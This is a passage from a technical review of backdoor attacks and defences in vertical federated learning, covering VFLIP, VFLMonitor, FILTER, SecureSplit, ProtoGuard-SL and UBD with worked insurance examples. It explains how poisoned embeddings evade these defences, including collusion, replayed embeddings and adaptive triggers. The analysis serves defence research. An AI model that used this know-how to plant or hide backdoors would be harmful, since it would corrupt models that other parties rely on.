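The distinction matters most to a defender who examines only the training, because an attacker who trains honestly leaves no poisoned embeddings to remove and no hidden association to prune. Liu, Lou and colleagues tested eight existing defences. Three (gradient clipping, gradient compression and differential privacy) had little lasting effect on the attack, but the tests had only two parties, so the attacker again supplied all the features. A method that looks for triggers in the embeddings during training found none. The table shows the attack's success rate under the other four defences and under the researchers' own check, which they designed for use at inference.

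| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.97% | 86.06% | 85.08% | 88.54% |
| Marvell | 80.30% | 81.49% | 77.51% | 80.47% |
| Confusional autoencoder | 86.04% | 78.69% | 84.54% | 88.63% |
| Pruning of suspicious neurons | 89.81% | 86.72% | 84.45% | 90.62% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 91.52% | 84.27% | 84.13% | 88.21% |
| Length check at inference | 0.08% | 6.55% | 36.47% | 62.78% |

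The results often varied by about ten points between runs, so most differences among the first five rows are too small to interpret. Marvell and the autoencoder hide labels, but the attacker's bottom model must still learn to distinguish the classes for the main task to work.

The length check records the longest embedding that each party sends once training has stabilised. At inference, it flags and replaces anything longer. It stopped the attack on the simple datasets but not on CINIC-10, where embeddings are more scattered. Scatter helps the attacker because the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have length 3, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), has length 2.12. The attacker can therefore amplify a shorter average more before it exceeds the limit. A lower limit would catch more attacks but also cause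 some false alarms.

Changes to training can still reduce a model's exposure to these attacks. Qiu and colleagues normalised every party's embedding, which removes the advantage of sending a long vector. When the attacker held a tenth of the features, this cut the success rate of their poisoned generation attack on the bankruptcy data from over 99% to 30%, but attackers with more than half of the features still succeeded. Normalisation should also cancel most of the triggerless attack's amplification, but Liu, Lou and colleagues did not test it. Pang and colleagues retrained their models on dominating inputs they had already found. This disabled 64.2% of those inputs on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10, with almost no change in accuracy. They doubt that retraining can eliminate new dominating inputs as long as every party contributes something useful, and warn that it gives the other parties more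 influence, and any of them could later turn malicious.

A replayed embedding is harder to catch than an amplified one. It has a normal length and lies among genuine members of the target class, because it is a real embedding of someone else. Adding a little noise would hide the repetition. The insurer would have to notice that the embedding does not fit what the clinic sends for the same applicant, and detection methods from 2024 onwards make this kind of comparison. But Qiu and colleagues point out that if there are only two sources of features, a mismatch does not show which one is false.

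## 2024–2025: Detecting and repairing embeddings at inference

The insurer cannot inspect the wearable firm's records or bottom model, and *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) points out that VFL lacks a way to audit whether a party computes its share of a prediction correctly. Several defences from 2024 and 2025 therefore use the embeddings the insurer has from every party, and check whether those for the same applicant are consistent with one another.

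The insurer first has to learn which embeddings normally occur together, because it cannot compare them number by number. The tenth number in the clinic's embedding, for example, has no connection with the tenth in the wearable firm's.

### The redundancy behind RVFR and CoPur

Two earlier defences, RVFR (2021) and CoPur (2022), try to recover the features that a malicious party has corrupted. They assume that few parties are malicious and that honest features are redundant. When the honest parties' embeddings are joined into one vector, that vector should therefore lie close to a structure with far fewer dimensions than the vector itself. This structure is a linear subspace in RVFR but can be curved in CoPur.

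Suppose three parties each send one number, and the numbers are always in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 when all the parties are honest. Every honest vector then lies on one line in three-dimensional space. If the insurer receives (1, 2, 9), it can put the vector back on the line by changing the last number to 3. Any other repair would change at least two numbers, so if only one party is malicious, it must be the third.

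The insurer has to learn the line from embeddings it has already received, most of which must be unpoisoned. The assumption is also harder to apply to graph data, where the embeddings of connected people depend on one another.

### VFLIP: predicting one party's embedding from another's

*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a masked autoencoder, a neural network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. After the joint training has finished, the active party trains the autoencoder on the embeddings from the last pass through the data. The training alternates between predicting a party's embedding from those of all the other parties and predicting it from that of just one other party.

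At inference, the active party uses the autoencoder to test every pair of embeddings. Let $h_k$ be the embedding that party $k$ sends for an applicant, and $\hat{h}_{j \to k}$ the autoencoder's prediction of it from party $j$'s embedding alone. The anomaly score is the distance between them:

$$s_{j \to k} = \lVert \hat{h}_{j \to k} - h_k \rVert$$

If the score exceeds a threshold $t_k$, party $k$'s embedding gets a vote against it. The threshold is

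$$t_k = \mu_k + \rho\,\sigma_k$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of party $k$'s scores in the training data. Cho and colleagues set $\rho$ to 2 on four datasets and 2.5 on the fifth. If $N$ parties supply embeddings, VFLIP removes any embedding with more than $N/2$ votes. The autoencoder then reconstructs all the embeddings from those that remain, and the top model makes its prediction from the reconstruction.

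For example, suppose the insurer has its own features and each party's embedding is a single number. A positive number is evidence of low risk. The top model adds the numbers and predicts low risk if the total is positive. Without an attack, the parties' numbers for the same person are usually similar, so the autoencoder predicts that each party's number will equal the one it is given. The training scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a threshold of 1.0 when $\rho$ is 2.

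A high-risk person now applies. The insurer's number is −1.8 and the clinic's is −2.1, but the wearable firm sends 5.0. The total is 1.1, so without a defence the model would predict low risk.

| Embedding under test | Score from insurer's | Score from clinic's | Score from wearable firm's | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer (−1.8) | – | 0.3 | 6.8 | 1 |
| Clinic (−2.1) | 0.3 | – | 7.1 | 1 |
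| Wearable firm (5.0) | 6.8 | 7.1 | – | 2 |

With three parties, VFLIP needs two votes to remove a number, so it removes only the wearable firm's. If the autoencoder averages the remaining two, it reconstructs all three as −1.95. The total becomes −5.85, and the model correctly predicts high risk.

### Why VFLIP can learn from poisoned embeddings

VFLIP does not require a separate set of clean embeddings, so its training data may include the attacker's triggers. An attacker that cannot change labels puts the trigger on target-class samples, so the autoencoder is trained on the trigger together with honest embeddings that also indicate the target class. At inference, the attacker puts the trigger on samples from other classes, a combination that was rare or absent in training.

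Poisoning makes the test less strict. Suppose the wearable firm sent 5.0 for some low-risk customers whose other numbers were about 2.0, which gives scores of 3.0. If these customers make up 5% of the training samples, the mean score rises to 0.63 and the standard deviation to 0.60, which raises the threshold for the firm's embedding from 1.0 to about 1.8. This is still far below the scores of 6.8 and 7.1 in the example, but a smaller trigger might now pass. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every defence designed specifically for VFL relies on clean reference embeddings, explicitly or implicitly. VFLIP relies on them implicitly, because its thresholds and predictions are useful only if most of the training embeddings are clean.

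### VFLIP's results

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP against VILLAIN and BadVFL (Xuan), both with one attacker among four parties and with three among eight. In the tests below, the attackers knew the training labels and poisoned half of the samples available to them, presumably half of the target class for these attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence, then with VFLIP.

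| Dataset | BadVFL (Xuan), 1 of 4 | VILLAIN, 1 of 4 | BadVFL (Xuan), 3 of 8 | VILLAIN, 3 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.50% / 5.52% | 99.84% / 2.79% | 99.37% / 8.12% | 100.00% / 5.68% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.46% / 4.92% | 99.97% / 2.34% | 99.88% / 5.37% | 100.00% / 2.24% |
| Imagenette | 92.21% / 3.79% | 97.38% / 1.87% | 98.50% / 3.00% | 99.84% / 3.06% |
| NUS-WIDE | 99.99% / 12.45% | 100.00% / 6.30% | 99.83% / 14.12% | 99.97% / 7.90% |
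| Bank Marketing | 92.14% / 12.54% | 99.98% / 9.43% | 99.98% / 17.65% | 100.00% / 17.12% |

Main-task accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points with one attacker and by 2.1 to 4.2 points with three. Two kinds of pruning, and a method that adds noise to the embeddings, barely weakened most of the attacks.

Training with clipped and noisy gradients helped in some cases. It reduced VILLAIN's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 86.96% to 20.40% when the attacker had to infer the labels and the poisoning budget was 10%, but only from 99.84% to 64.13% when the attacker knew the labels and the budget was 50%. The noise barely affected label inference, which was 88% accurate with noise and 89% without. The defence probably worked by making a rare trigger harder to learn, and Cho and colleagues found that its effect weakened as the poisoning budget grew.

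The main tests used a VILLAIN trigger of strength 4 on Imagenette and 3 on the other datasets, whereas Bai and colleagues' original experiments used 0.4 by default. Because a stronger trigger is easier to detect, Cho and colleagues varied the strength from 0.1 to 4.5 and report that VFLIP also worked against weak triggers. They attribute this to the reconstruction, which can smooth out a small pattern even when the vote fails to detect it.

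On some datasets, VFLIP's autoencoder needs both training tasks. Main-task accuracy on Imagenette was 70% to 73% when the autoencoder learned both, but only 25% to 41% when it learned just to predict one embedding from all the others. This is probably because the autoencoder receives one embedding at a time during the vote, which it would never have seen in training. It would then predict even honest parties' embeddings poorly, and VFLIP would remove many of them.

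Cho and colleagues also designed an attack against VFLIP itself. In the last pass through the training data, the attacker adds its trigger to some samples from other classes, so that the autoencoder learns to accept the combination it is supposed to flag. As the share of these samples grew, the ASR under VFLIP rose slightly, but the ASR without a defence fell sharply because the top model unlearned the link between the trigger and the target class. An attacker that expected VFLIP could accept a weaker backdoor, but in these tests it would have gained little by doing so.

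Mistakes in label inference may have a similar effect by accident. On the three photograph datasets, BadVFL (Xuan) had an ASR of about 14% under VFLIP when the attacker inferred the labels and 4% to 6% when it knew them, although the attack with inferred labels was weaker without a defence. Wrong inferences put triggers on samples from other classes, which could make those combinations look normal to the autoencoder. The two attackers also had different poisoning budgets, so the tests do not isolate this cause.

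*ProtoGuard-SL* reports weaker results for VFLIP. In its experiments, which also had one attacker among four parties, ASR under VFLIP was between 27% and 39%, and main-task accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Those experiments used simpler bottom models and much larger batches, and were meant to show the advantages of another defence. VFLIP reduced accuracy even more in Zhao and colleagues' 2026 benchmark.

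### VFLMonitor: comparing the parties' most likely classes

VFLMonitor (Xu and colleagues, 2025) defends against hijacking by one party, the kind of attack that Qiu and colleagues introduced. It compares the predictions made from the embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. Because the active party has the labels, it can train a small classifier on each party's embeddings and use the $k$ most likely classes, called the top-$k$ predictions.

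The choice of $k$ determines how much disagreement the test tolerates. Suppose the insurer has five risk classes, from A (lowest) to E (highest), and treats two parties as agreeing if their lists overlap. The applicant is high-risk, but the wearable firm sends a false embedding that points to A.

| $k$ | Insurer's features | Clinic | Wearable firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | E | A | No two agree, so no party stands out |
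| 2 | D, E | E, D | A, B | Only the wearable firm disagrees |
| 4 | D, E, C, B | E, D, C, B | A, B, C, D | All agree, so there is no alarm |

Zhao and colleagues found that $k$ strongly affects both the share of attacks that VFLMonitor detects and the share of honest samples it flags. The best value differs between datasets, and an active party cannot tune it without examples of attacks.

In a task with two classes, any list of two contains both, so only $k = 1$ gives information. Honest parties then disagree often. If the clinic's data alone give the right class for 80% of people and the wearable firm's for 70%, and their errors are independent, the two will disagree about 38% of people (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), so an insurer that treated every disagreement as an attack would flag more than a third of its honest applicants.

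Zhao and colleagues list VFLMonitor among the defences that claim to restore the correct prediction as well as detect attacks. Once one party stands out, the active party can do this by ignoring that party's embedding and relying on the others. The repaired prediction is limited by the information the remaining parties hold. The active party also needs trustworthy embeddings to learn what each party's data normally predict, and Zhao and colleagues list VFLMonitor among the defences that depend on clean references.

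### GBD: how the top model responds

*General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces GBD, a method that looks for the backdoor's effect on the model. GBD uses the correlation between triggered samples and the target label, and the difference between the model's responses to clean and triggered samples. It turns these into two scores, class activation probability and class activation contribution, which estimate how likely a sample is to contain a trigger. The paper reports high detection accuracy on tabular and image data.

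GBD assumes that triggered samples produce a distinctive response. This is plausible for a planted backdoor, because the attacker trains the top model to let one pattern outweigh everything else. It is less certain when an attacker trains honestly and then replays a real embedding from a low-risk customer, because the top model has learned no special response to that embedding. GBD needs clean reference embeddings too, because the active party can measure a difference in responses only if it knows how the model responds to clean samples.

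GBD detects attacks but does not repair the prediction. An insurer could send flagged applicants to a human underwriter, but this would be practical only if there were few false alarms.

### Normalisation and dropout

Two simpler measures do not try to identify an attacker and need no clean reference data. Embedding normalisation, which Zhao and colleagues take from Qiu and colleagues' work on hijacking, brings every party's embedding to a common scale before the top model receives it. One way is to divide the vector by its length:

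$$h_k \leftarrow \frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k \rVert}$$

For instance, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an attacker multiplies the original vector by four and sends (12, 16), the result is still (0.6, 0.8), so the amplification has no effect.

Normalisation does not change a vector's direction, so a trigger can still work if the top model responds to its direction. It also discards information when honest embeddings are longer for clearer cases. The clinic might send (3, 4) for a patient with severe heart disease and (0.3, 0.4) for one with a mild form, and the top model would receive the same vector for both.

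Embedding dropout, which Zhao and colleagues take from the VFLMonitor paper, randomly switches off parts of the embeddings during training, so the top model should learn to rely on more of its input. If dropout sometimes removes the wearable firm's whole embedding, for example, the model has to learn to predict risk from the clinic's and the insurer's data.

But dropout could also strengthen a trigger. In the earlier two-class example, with $u = 2$ from the clinic and $v = 2$ from the wearable firm's ordinary features, the model gave the low-risk class a probability of 98.2%, so the trigger's weight grew by only 0.018 times the learning rate. If dropout removes the clinic's evidence for that step, the probability falls to 88.1% and the factor rises to 0.119, more than six times as large. If dropout removes the trigger instead, the trigger's weight doesn't grow in that step. The net effect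 depends on which parts dropout removes and how often.

### When agreement is the wrong test

A defence that relies on agreement needs enough honest parties with overlapping information. VFLIP's vote cannot work with two parties, because removing an embedding takes more than one vote and only one other party can vote. Lowering the threshold to one vote does not help, because when two embeddings mismatch, each gets a high score when checked against the other. In the redundancy example, if honest numbers from two parties are in the ratio 1 : 2 and the insurer receives (1, 8), it could change the second number to 2 or the first to 4, and it has no basis in the data for choosing between them.

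VFLIP would still reconstruct both embeddings, which might weaken a small trigger. The insurer is also better off if one of the two embeddings is its own, since it then knows which to trust. But an insurer that could predict risk well from its own features would have little reason to recruit the wearable firm. Cho and colleagues tested only four and eight parties, while many of the attacks were first tested with two.

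Colluding parties can make VFLIP remove an honest party's embedding. Suppose the clinic joins the wearable firm's attack and, for the same high-risk applicant, sends 2.2 while the wearable firm sends 2.0. The insurer's own number is −1.8. Because the two false numbers are close, each gets only one vote for removal, while the insurer's gets two. VFLIP removes the only honest embedding and reconstructs it as about 2.1, which raises the total from 2.4 to 6.3. The insurer can prevent this by exempting its own embedding from removal, but two similar false embeddings still outnumber it.

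Cho and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the parties are malicious. With three attackers among eight parties, removing an embedding takes five votes, which is exactly the number of honest parties. If the attackers' embeddings fit together, every honest party's embedding therefore has to produce a high score. VFLIP managed this in most cases, but the attackers used VILLAIN and BadVFL (Xuan), which were not designed to make several parties' embeddings agree. Lee and colleagues tested their cooperative attack mainly with five attackers among ten clients, where removal would take six votes but only five clients were honest.

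A legitimate embedding that disagrees with the others can look exactly like an attack. Suppose an applicant exercises regularly and has never made an insurance claim, but the clinic has just diagnosed a serious heart condition. The insurer's embedding is 1.8, the wearable firm's is 2.1 and the clinic's is −5.0. They total −1.1, so without a defence the model correctly predicts high risk. VFLIP removes the clinic's embedding because it fits neither of the others, then reconstructs all three as 1.95. The total is now 5.85 and the insurer accepts the applicant.

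VFLIP's tests on photographs probably contained few such cases, since each party held part of the same picture and could often recognise the object from it. The parties' features probably overlap less in NUS-WIDE, which combines image features with text, and in the Bank Marketing records. Attacks also succeeded most often against VFLIP on these two datasets.

If the training data contain many patients like this one, the autoencoder will often predict the clinic's embedding badly, which will raise the clinic's threshold. VFLIP will then remove fewer honest diagnoses, but a dishonest clinic will have more room to send false embeddings.

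Tampering that leaves the embeddings plausible is hard to detect. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* describes VeFIT, an attack in which a party covertly alters its data and bottom model at inference. It lowered the accuracy of the active party's predictions by 34.49% on average, and existing defences detected it little better than random guessing.

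## 2025–2026: Filtering poisoned embeddings during training

VFLIP and similar defences leave the backdoor in the model and try to detect the trigger when the attacker uses it. The active party can also try to train a clean top model even though some training batches contain triggers. Unlike at inference, it knows every sample's label during training, so it can look for triggers by comparing samples of the same class. Unlike a vote between embeddings, this can work with only two parties. But it doesn't protect against attacks that don't interfere with training.

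### Why established methods transfer poorly

*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) gives three reasons why defences from ordinary training work less well in VFL. First, the active party can prune only its own top model. Second, to retrain on a separate clean dataset, the active party must split each sample's features the same way they are split among the parties, and it often does not know how. Third, anti-backdoor learning looks for samples whose loss falls unusually early, but a passive party can send honest embeddings for most of the training and start poisoning after the method has sorted the samples.

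Methods from horizontal federated learning do not do much better. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui et al., 2026) adapted several of them to vertical split learning and tested them against the VILLAIN attack on CIFAR-10, which had an attack success rate of 76% without a defence. Trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values in each position, reduced this to 57%. Multi-Krum, which keeps the embeddings closest to their neighbours, reduced it to 48%, and HDBSCAN, which groups embeddings by density, reduced it to 55%. These methods rely on poisoned embeddings standing out, but embeddings of different samples vary so much that poisoned ones may not.

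### FILTER's search for copies

FILTER defends against an attacker who already knows enough labels to poison the right samples. The active party applies no defence for the first 84 of 100 epochs and lets any backdoor form. It then applies two filters and trains a second top model, which replaces the first at inference.

The first filter looks for attackers who send the same vector for many people, as in the He attack. Within each batch, the active party compares the embeddings that one party sent for samples with the same label:

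$$d_{i,j} = \lVert h_{i,k} - h_{j,k} \rVert_2 \quad \text{where } y_i = y_j$$

The filter groups embeddings that lie within a threshold $\tau = 0.001$ of each other, then assigns random labels to those in each party's largest group. On CIFAR-10, the He attack's success rate was 0.18% with the filter and 84.86% without it.

The threshold is very small. If an embedding has 64 numbers and the attacker adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$ to each, two noisy copies of the same embedding are about $s\sqrt{128}$ apart. With $s = 0.0001$, the distance is already 0.0011. The attacker in the CIFAR-10 test did add noise, but probably very little. Hu and colleagues argue that strong noise would weaken the backdoor, and the He attack failed on their other four datasets when they added any noise. A threshold of 0.1 also stopped the He attack, but it raised the ASR of BadVFL (Naseri)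 from 23% to 52%.

Honest parties can also send identical embeddings. If the wearable firm knew only each customer's age group and region, thousands of customers would have the same record and therefore the same embedding. The filter would then give random labels to honest samples.

### The second top model

VILLAIN adds its trigger to genuine embeddings, so it produces no copies. FILTER's second filter uses the loss instead, in three stages:

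1. **Warm-up.** At the 85th pass, the active party creates a new top model with random parameters. It trains this model on the 15% of each batch with the highest loss under the old top model. The old model should have learned the trigger so well that poisoned samples have a very low loss and stay out of this selection.
2. **Expansion.** A model trained only on a few difficult samples performs poorly, so from the 86th pass the active party gradually uses more of each batch. It now picks samples by a score that compares the two models.
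3. **Unlearning.** From the 98th pass, the active party shuffles the labels of the lowest-scoring 10% and trains the new model on them together with the rest.

During expansion, the share $p$ of each batch grows according to

$$p_t = \min\left(0.9,\; p_{t-1} + 0.15\,(1 - p_{t-1})\right)$$

This gives 15%, 27.75%, 38.6% and so on, and reaches about 90% just as unlearning begins. With $\ell_{\text{old}}$ and $\ell_{\text{new}}$ for a sample's loss under the two models, the score is

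$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\ell_{\text{old}}}{\left|\ell_{\text{old}} - \ell_{\text{new}}\right|}$$

A customer with a trigger might have a loss of 0.01 under the old model, which has learned the trigger, and 2.01 under the new one, which has not. The score is 0.01 / (2.01 − 0.01) = 0.005. An honest customer with losses of 0.10 and 0.30 scores 0.5, so the new model trains on the honest customer first.

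The ratio matters because some honest customers are hard to classify. An honest customer with losses of 1.0 and 3.0 has the same difference, 2.0, as the poisoned sample, but scores 0.5. When Hu and colleagues used only the squared difference, VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 31.44% instead of 10.52%, and BadVFL (Naseri) reached 83.31%.

Unlearning counters poisoned samples that slip into the new model's training data. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. Without this stage, VILLAIN's attack success rate (ASR) was 55.13%. Some clean samples also get wrong labels, but Hu and colleagues expect little harm because the new model misclassifies most of them anyway.

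### How well FILTER works

The main tests used two passive parties, each with half of the features, and a poisoning rate of 3%. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with the ASR first and main-task accuracy second. "Fake gradients" means that the active party sends invented gradients to the passive parties. The fixed pattern overwrites a few positions of the embedding.

| Defence | VILLAIN | He attack | BadVFL (Naseri) | Fixed pattern |
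|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% / 72.3% | 94.0% / 72.6% | 73.1% / 71.9% | 88.7% / 72.4% |
| Fake gradients | 5.5% / 31.7% | 100.0% / 34.6% | 17.8% / 30.4% | 98.8% / 38.1% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 67.1% / 71.6% | 99.9% / 70.6% | 82.5% / 69.2% | 71.2% / 71.4% |
| Pruning of the top model | 87.5% / 52.5% | 0.0% / 39.4% | 88.0% / 55.0% | 89.9% / 58.7% |
| Confusional autoencoder | 81.1% / 63.9% | 6.2% / 41.6% | 59.0% / 70.5% | 83.3% / 61.3% |
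| FILTER | 10.5% / 70.7% | 0.2% / 69.5% | 23.3% / 70.2% | 17.4% / 71.4% |

FILTER is the only defence in the table that weakens all four attacks without ruining the model. The confusional autoencoder, which disguises the labels, mostly fails against attackers who already know which samples to poison. It stopped the He attack, but it also reduced accuracy by 31 points.

Hu and colleagues combine accuracy and ASR into a defence effectiveness score. With $A$ for main-task accuracy, $C$ for the number of classes and the subscript 0 for values without a defence, it is

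$$\text{DES} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{A_0} - \frac{\text{ASR}}{\max(1/C,\; \text{ASR}_0)} + 1\right)$$

For VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, this gives ½ (70.7/72.3 − 10.5/91.0 + 1) = ½ (0.978 − 0.115 + 1) = 0.931. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

FILTER's average scores over the five datasets are all at least 0.841, but it scores 0.687 for BadVFL (Naseri) on MNIST, which contradicts the paper's claim of at least 0.8 for every attack and dataset. In that MNIST test, FILTER reduced the ASR only from 45.9% to 27.3%, and both fake gradients and the autoencoder scored higher.

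Hu and colleagues attribute this to the warm-up, which needs poisoned samples to have a low loss. If an attack succeeds less than half the time, the old model has not learned the trigger well. BadVFL (Naseri) also brings the embeddings of the two classes together, so even a top model that never trained on a poisoned sample might confuse them.

Some figures for this attack are also uncertain. The paper gives the attack's ASR under FILTER on CIFAR-10 as 23.3% in one place and 28.5% in another, apparently for the same test. On CINIC-10, the undefended results for BadVFL (Naseri) and VILLAIN are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

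The results on Bank Marketing provide little evidence of how well FILTER works. Its main-task accuracy was 88.1% or 88.2% against every attack, and its ASR was zero. Nearly nine in ten records belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would be about as accurate. If the attacker's target were the other class, that model would also have an ASR of zero and an effectiveness score of about 0.99.

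FILTER also worked with four and eight parties on the two photograph datasets, where it usually kept the ASR below 20%. BadVFL (Naseri) was one of the exceptions, reaching 32.31% on CIFAR-10 with two parties and VGG-16 bottom models.

An attacker might try to avoid the filters by choosing when to poison. Hu and colleagues tested an attack that started at the 90th pass, after FILTER had begun, and another that stopped at the 97th, just before unlearning. FILTER kept the ASR low in both cases, and the timing also weakened the attacks. Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts the trigger to the filters, for example by keeping the loss on poisoned samples higher.

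### SecureSplit: one centre for all embeddings

SecureSplit filters embeddings without using the loss. Poisoned embeddings can lie close to clean ones, so the active party first transforms the embeddings to separate the two. It then removes those far from the majority, assuming that most training embeddings are clean.

The defence first compresses each combined embedding to two numbers with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. A polynomial transformation then expands these two numbers into a longer vector by adding their powers and products. This can stretch the distances between points. For example, squaring 1 and 3 gives 1 and 9, which widens the gap from 2 to 8. The transformation cannot restore information lost in the compression, because every new number is calculated from the two that remain.

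Next, the active party calculates the median $\Lambda$ of the transformed embeddings, separately for each position, and finds the smallest radius $R$ around it that contains at least half of them. Keeping only those would discard many honest samples, so it enlarges the radius:

$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R$$

Here $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and $\alpha$ is 1.5. The radius grows by 50% if the variance is 0.5 and by 10% if it is 8.5. Dou and colleagues reason that an attack increases the variance, so the filter should be stricter when the variance is high.

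The tests used four passive parties, one of them malicious, and a poisoning rate of 1%. Across four image datasets and four published attacks, SecureSplit reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 2% and 9%. VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 76% to 6%, while main-task accuracy rose from 84% to 85%. Filtering the original, untransformed embeddings with the median and the unenlarged radius left VILLAIN's ASR at 61%, so most of the protection came from the transformation.

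Dou and colleagues also designed an attack against SecureSplit. The attacker knows the median and the radius, and searches for the strongest trigger that stays within that radius of the median. On CIFAR-10, the attack's ASR was 8% with one attacker among four parties and 14% with three among eight. This is better evidence of SecureSplit's robustness than tests with older attacks alone, but the attacker could adjust only the trigger's strength, not its pattern.

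Using one median for all classes is risky when the classes differ in size. Suppose 95% of the insurer's customers are ordinary risks and 5% are high risks, and the transformation separates the two groups well. The median and the half of the embeddings closest to it then lie among the ordinary customers. Since the radius can grow by two thirds at most, the filter could discard every high-risk customer's embedding. All four datasets in the paper have ten classes of roughly equal size, so the tests would not reveal this problem.

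### ProtoGuard-SL: one centre for each class

*ProtoGuard-SL*, from April 2026, shares an author with SecureSplit but compares each embedding only with others of the same class. The active party first computes a prototype $p_c$ for each class, the position-by-position median of its embeddings. It then describes every embedding by its cosine similarity to all the prototypes:

$$v_i = \left(\cos(h_i, p_1),\, \dots,\, \cos(h_i, p_C)\right)$$

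Here $h_i$ is the combined embedding from all parties. The active party computes the median profile $\mu_c$ of each class and measures each embedding's deviation as its distance from its own class's median, $s_i = \lVert v_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert_2$.

Suppose the insurer has three classes, and the median profile of low-risk customers is (0.1, 0.3, 0.9), so they are most similar to the low-risk prototype. An honest customer with the profile (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) has a deviation of 0.1. A customer with a trigger has the profile (0.5, 0.3, 0.6) and a deviation of 0.5.

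The filter uses only the rank of each deviation. If class $c$ has $n_c$ embeddings, the p-value of embedding $i$ is

$$\text{p-value}_i = \frac{\left(\text{number of embeddings in the class with } s \geq s_i\right) + 1}{n_c + 1}$$

The active party keeps embeddings with a p-value above a threshold $\alpha$ (0.5 by default). The table applies this rule to a class of nine customers, of whom only the last has a trigger.

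| Deviation | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Result | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop |

The filter removes the poisoned embedding along with three honest ones. It would still remove four embeddings if all nine customers were honest, because the ranks would be the same. In a large class without ties, a threshold of $\alpha$ always removes about a fraction $\alpha$ of the embeddings, so the default setting removes about half of every class.

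This seems excessive when only 5% of the samples contain a trigger, but a lower threshold did not work. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN's ASR was 68% with a threshold of 0.3, 6% with 0.5 and 5% with 0.7. With 0.9 it was 9%, but main-task accuracy dropped from 83% to 57%.

One explanation is that the 5% is a share of the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so an attacker who puts all the triggers in one class poisons half of it. Discarding 30% of that class cannot remove all the poisoned samples, but discarding 50% could be just enough. If the 5% is instead a share of the target class, the result at 0.3 is a bad sign for the method, because the poisoned samples would often fall outside the most unusual 30%. The paper does not specify which.

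With the default threshold, ProtoGuard-SL reduced the ASR to between 3% and 8% for VILLAIN, the He attack and BadVFL (Naseri) on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Bank Marketing. When it did not compare each embedding with all the prototypes, VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 36%.

Main-task accuracy under VILLAIN rose from 80% to 83%, which is surprising because the filter discards about half of the training samples. The baseline is also surprisingly high. ProtoGuard-SL and SecureSplit both report about 80% accuracy or more on CIFAR-10 with four parties and fully connected bottom models, which usually do much worse on photographs than convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues' four-party models reached only 64% to 68% with ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The papers' training settings differ, but independent researchers would still need to reproduce these results before an insurer could rely on them.

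### UBD: repairing the top model after training

*Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents UBD, a method that repairs the top model after joint training finishes. UBD uses the stored training embeddings to estimate the trigger, then trains the top model to ignore it. It also needs clean validation samples from every class, for which the researchers set aside 5% of the training set.

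For each class, the active party takes the training samples that the model classifies correctly and divides their embeddings into two clusters. It assumes that the smaller cluster contains the poisoned samples. The estimated trigger is the difference between two averages:

$$\hat{\delta}_c = \text{mean}(\text{smaller cluster}) - \text{mean}(\text{clean samples of class } c)$$

If the smaller cluster averages (2.5, 1.2, 1.1, 1.5) and the clean samples average (2.1, 0.8, 1.5, 1.9), the estimate is (0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4), a pattern like VILLAIN's. For each class $c$, the active party adds the class's estimate to clean samples of the other classes and checks how often the model then predicts $c$. It treats the class with the highest rate as the attacker's target.

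Finally, the active party retrains only the top model on the clean samples, with and without the estimated trigger. The loss rewards the correct class in both cases and penalises predicting the target class when the trigger is present. A further term keeps the average and variance of the top model's internal values close to those from the original training.

In tests with two parties, UBD reduced VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.82% to 1.35% with almost no change in accuracy. On CINIC-10, the ASR fell from 99.93% to 5.74%, and accuracy fell from 75.16% to 71.68%. UBD also reduced the ASR of label replacement to between 0% and 10.84% on four datasets. Chen and colleagues did not test UBD against the He attack, whose replacement vector does not correspond to a fixed addition.

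The clustering was much less reliable than the repair. On CINIC-10, it flagged 53.10% of VILLAIN's poisoned samples but also 44.49% of clean ones, which is close to guessing. The repair may still have worked because it uses averages. If half of the target class contains the trigger, 54% of the flagged cluster is poisoned at these rates. Subtracting the clean average then leaves a vector in the trigger's direction, at roughly half its size. If only 5% of the class were poisoned, about 6% of the trigger would remain.

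Chen and colleagues also compared UBD with BTI-DBF, another method that reconstructs triggers. The table lists identical BTI-DBF results for CINIC-10 and ImageNette, including the standard deviations, so at least one set is probably wrong.

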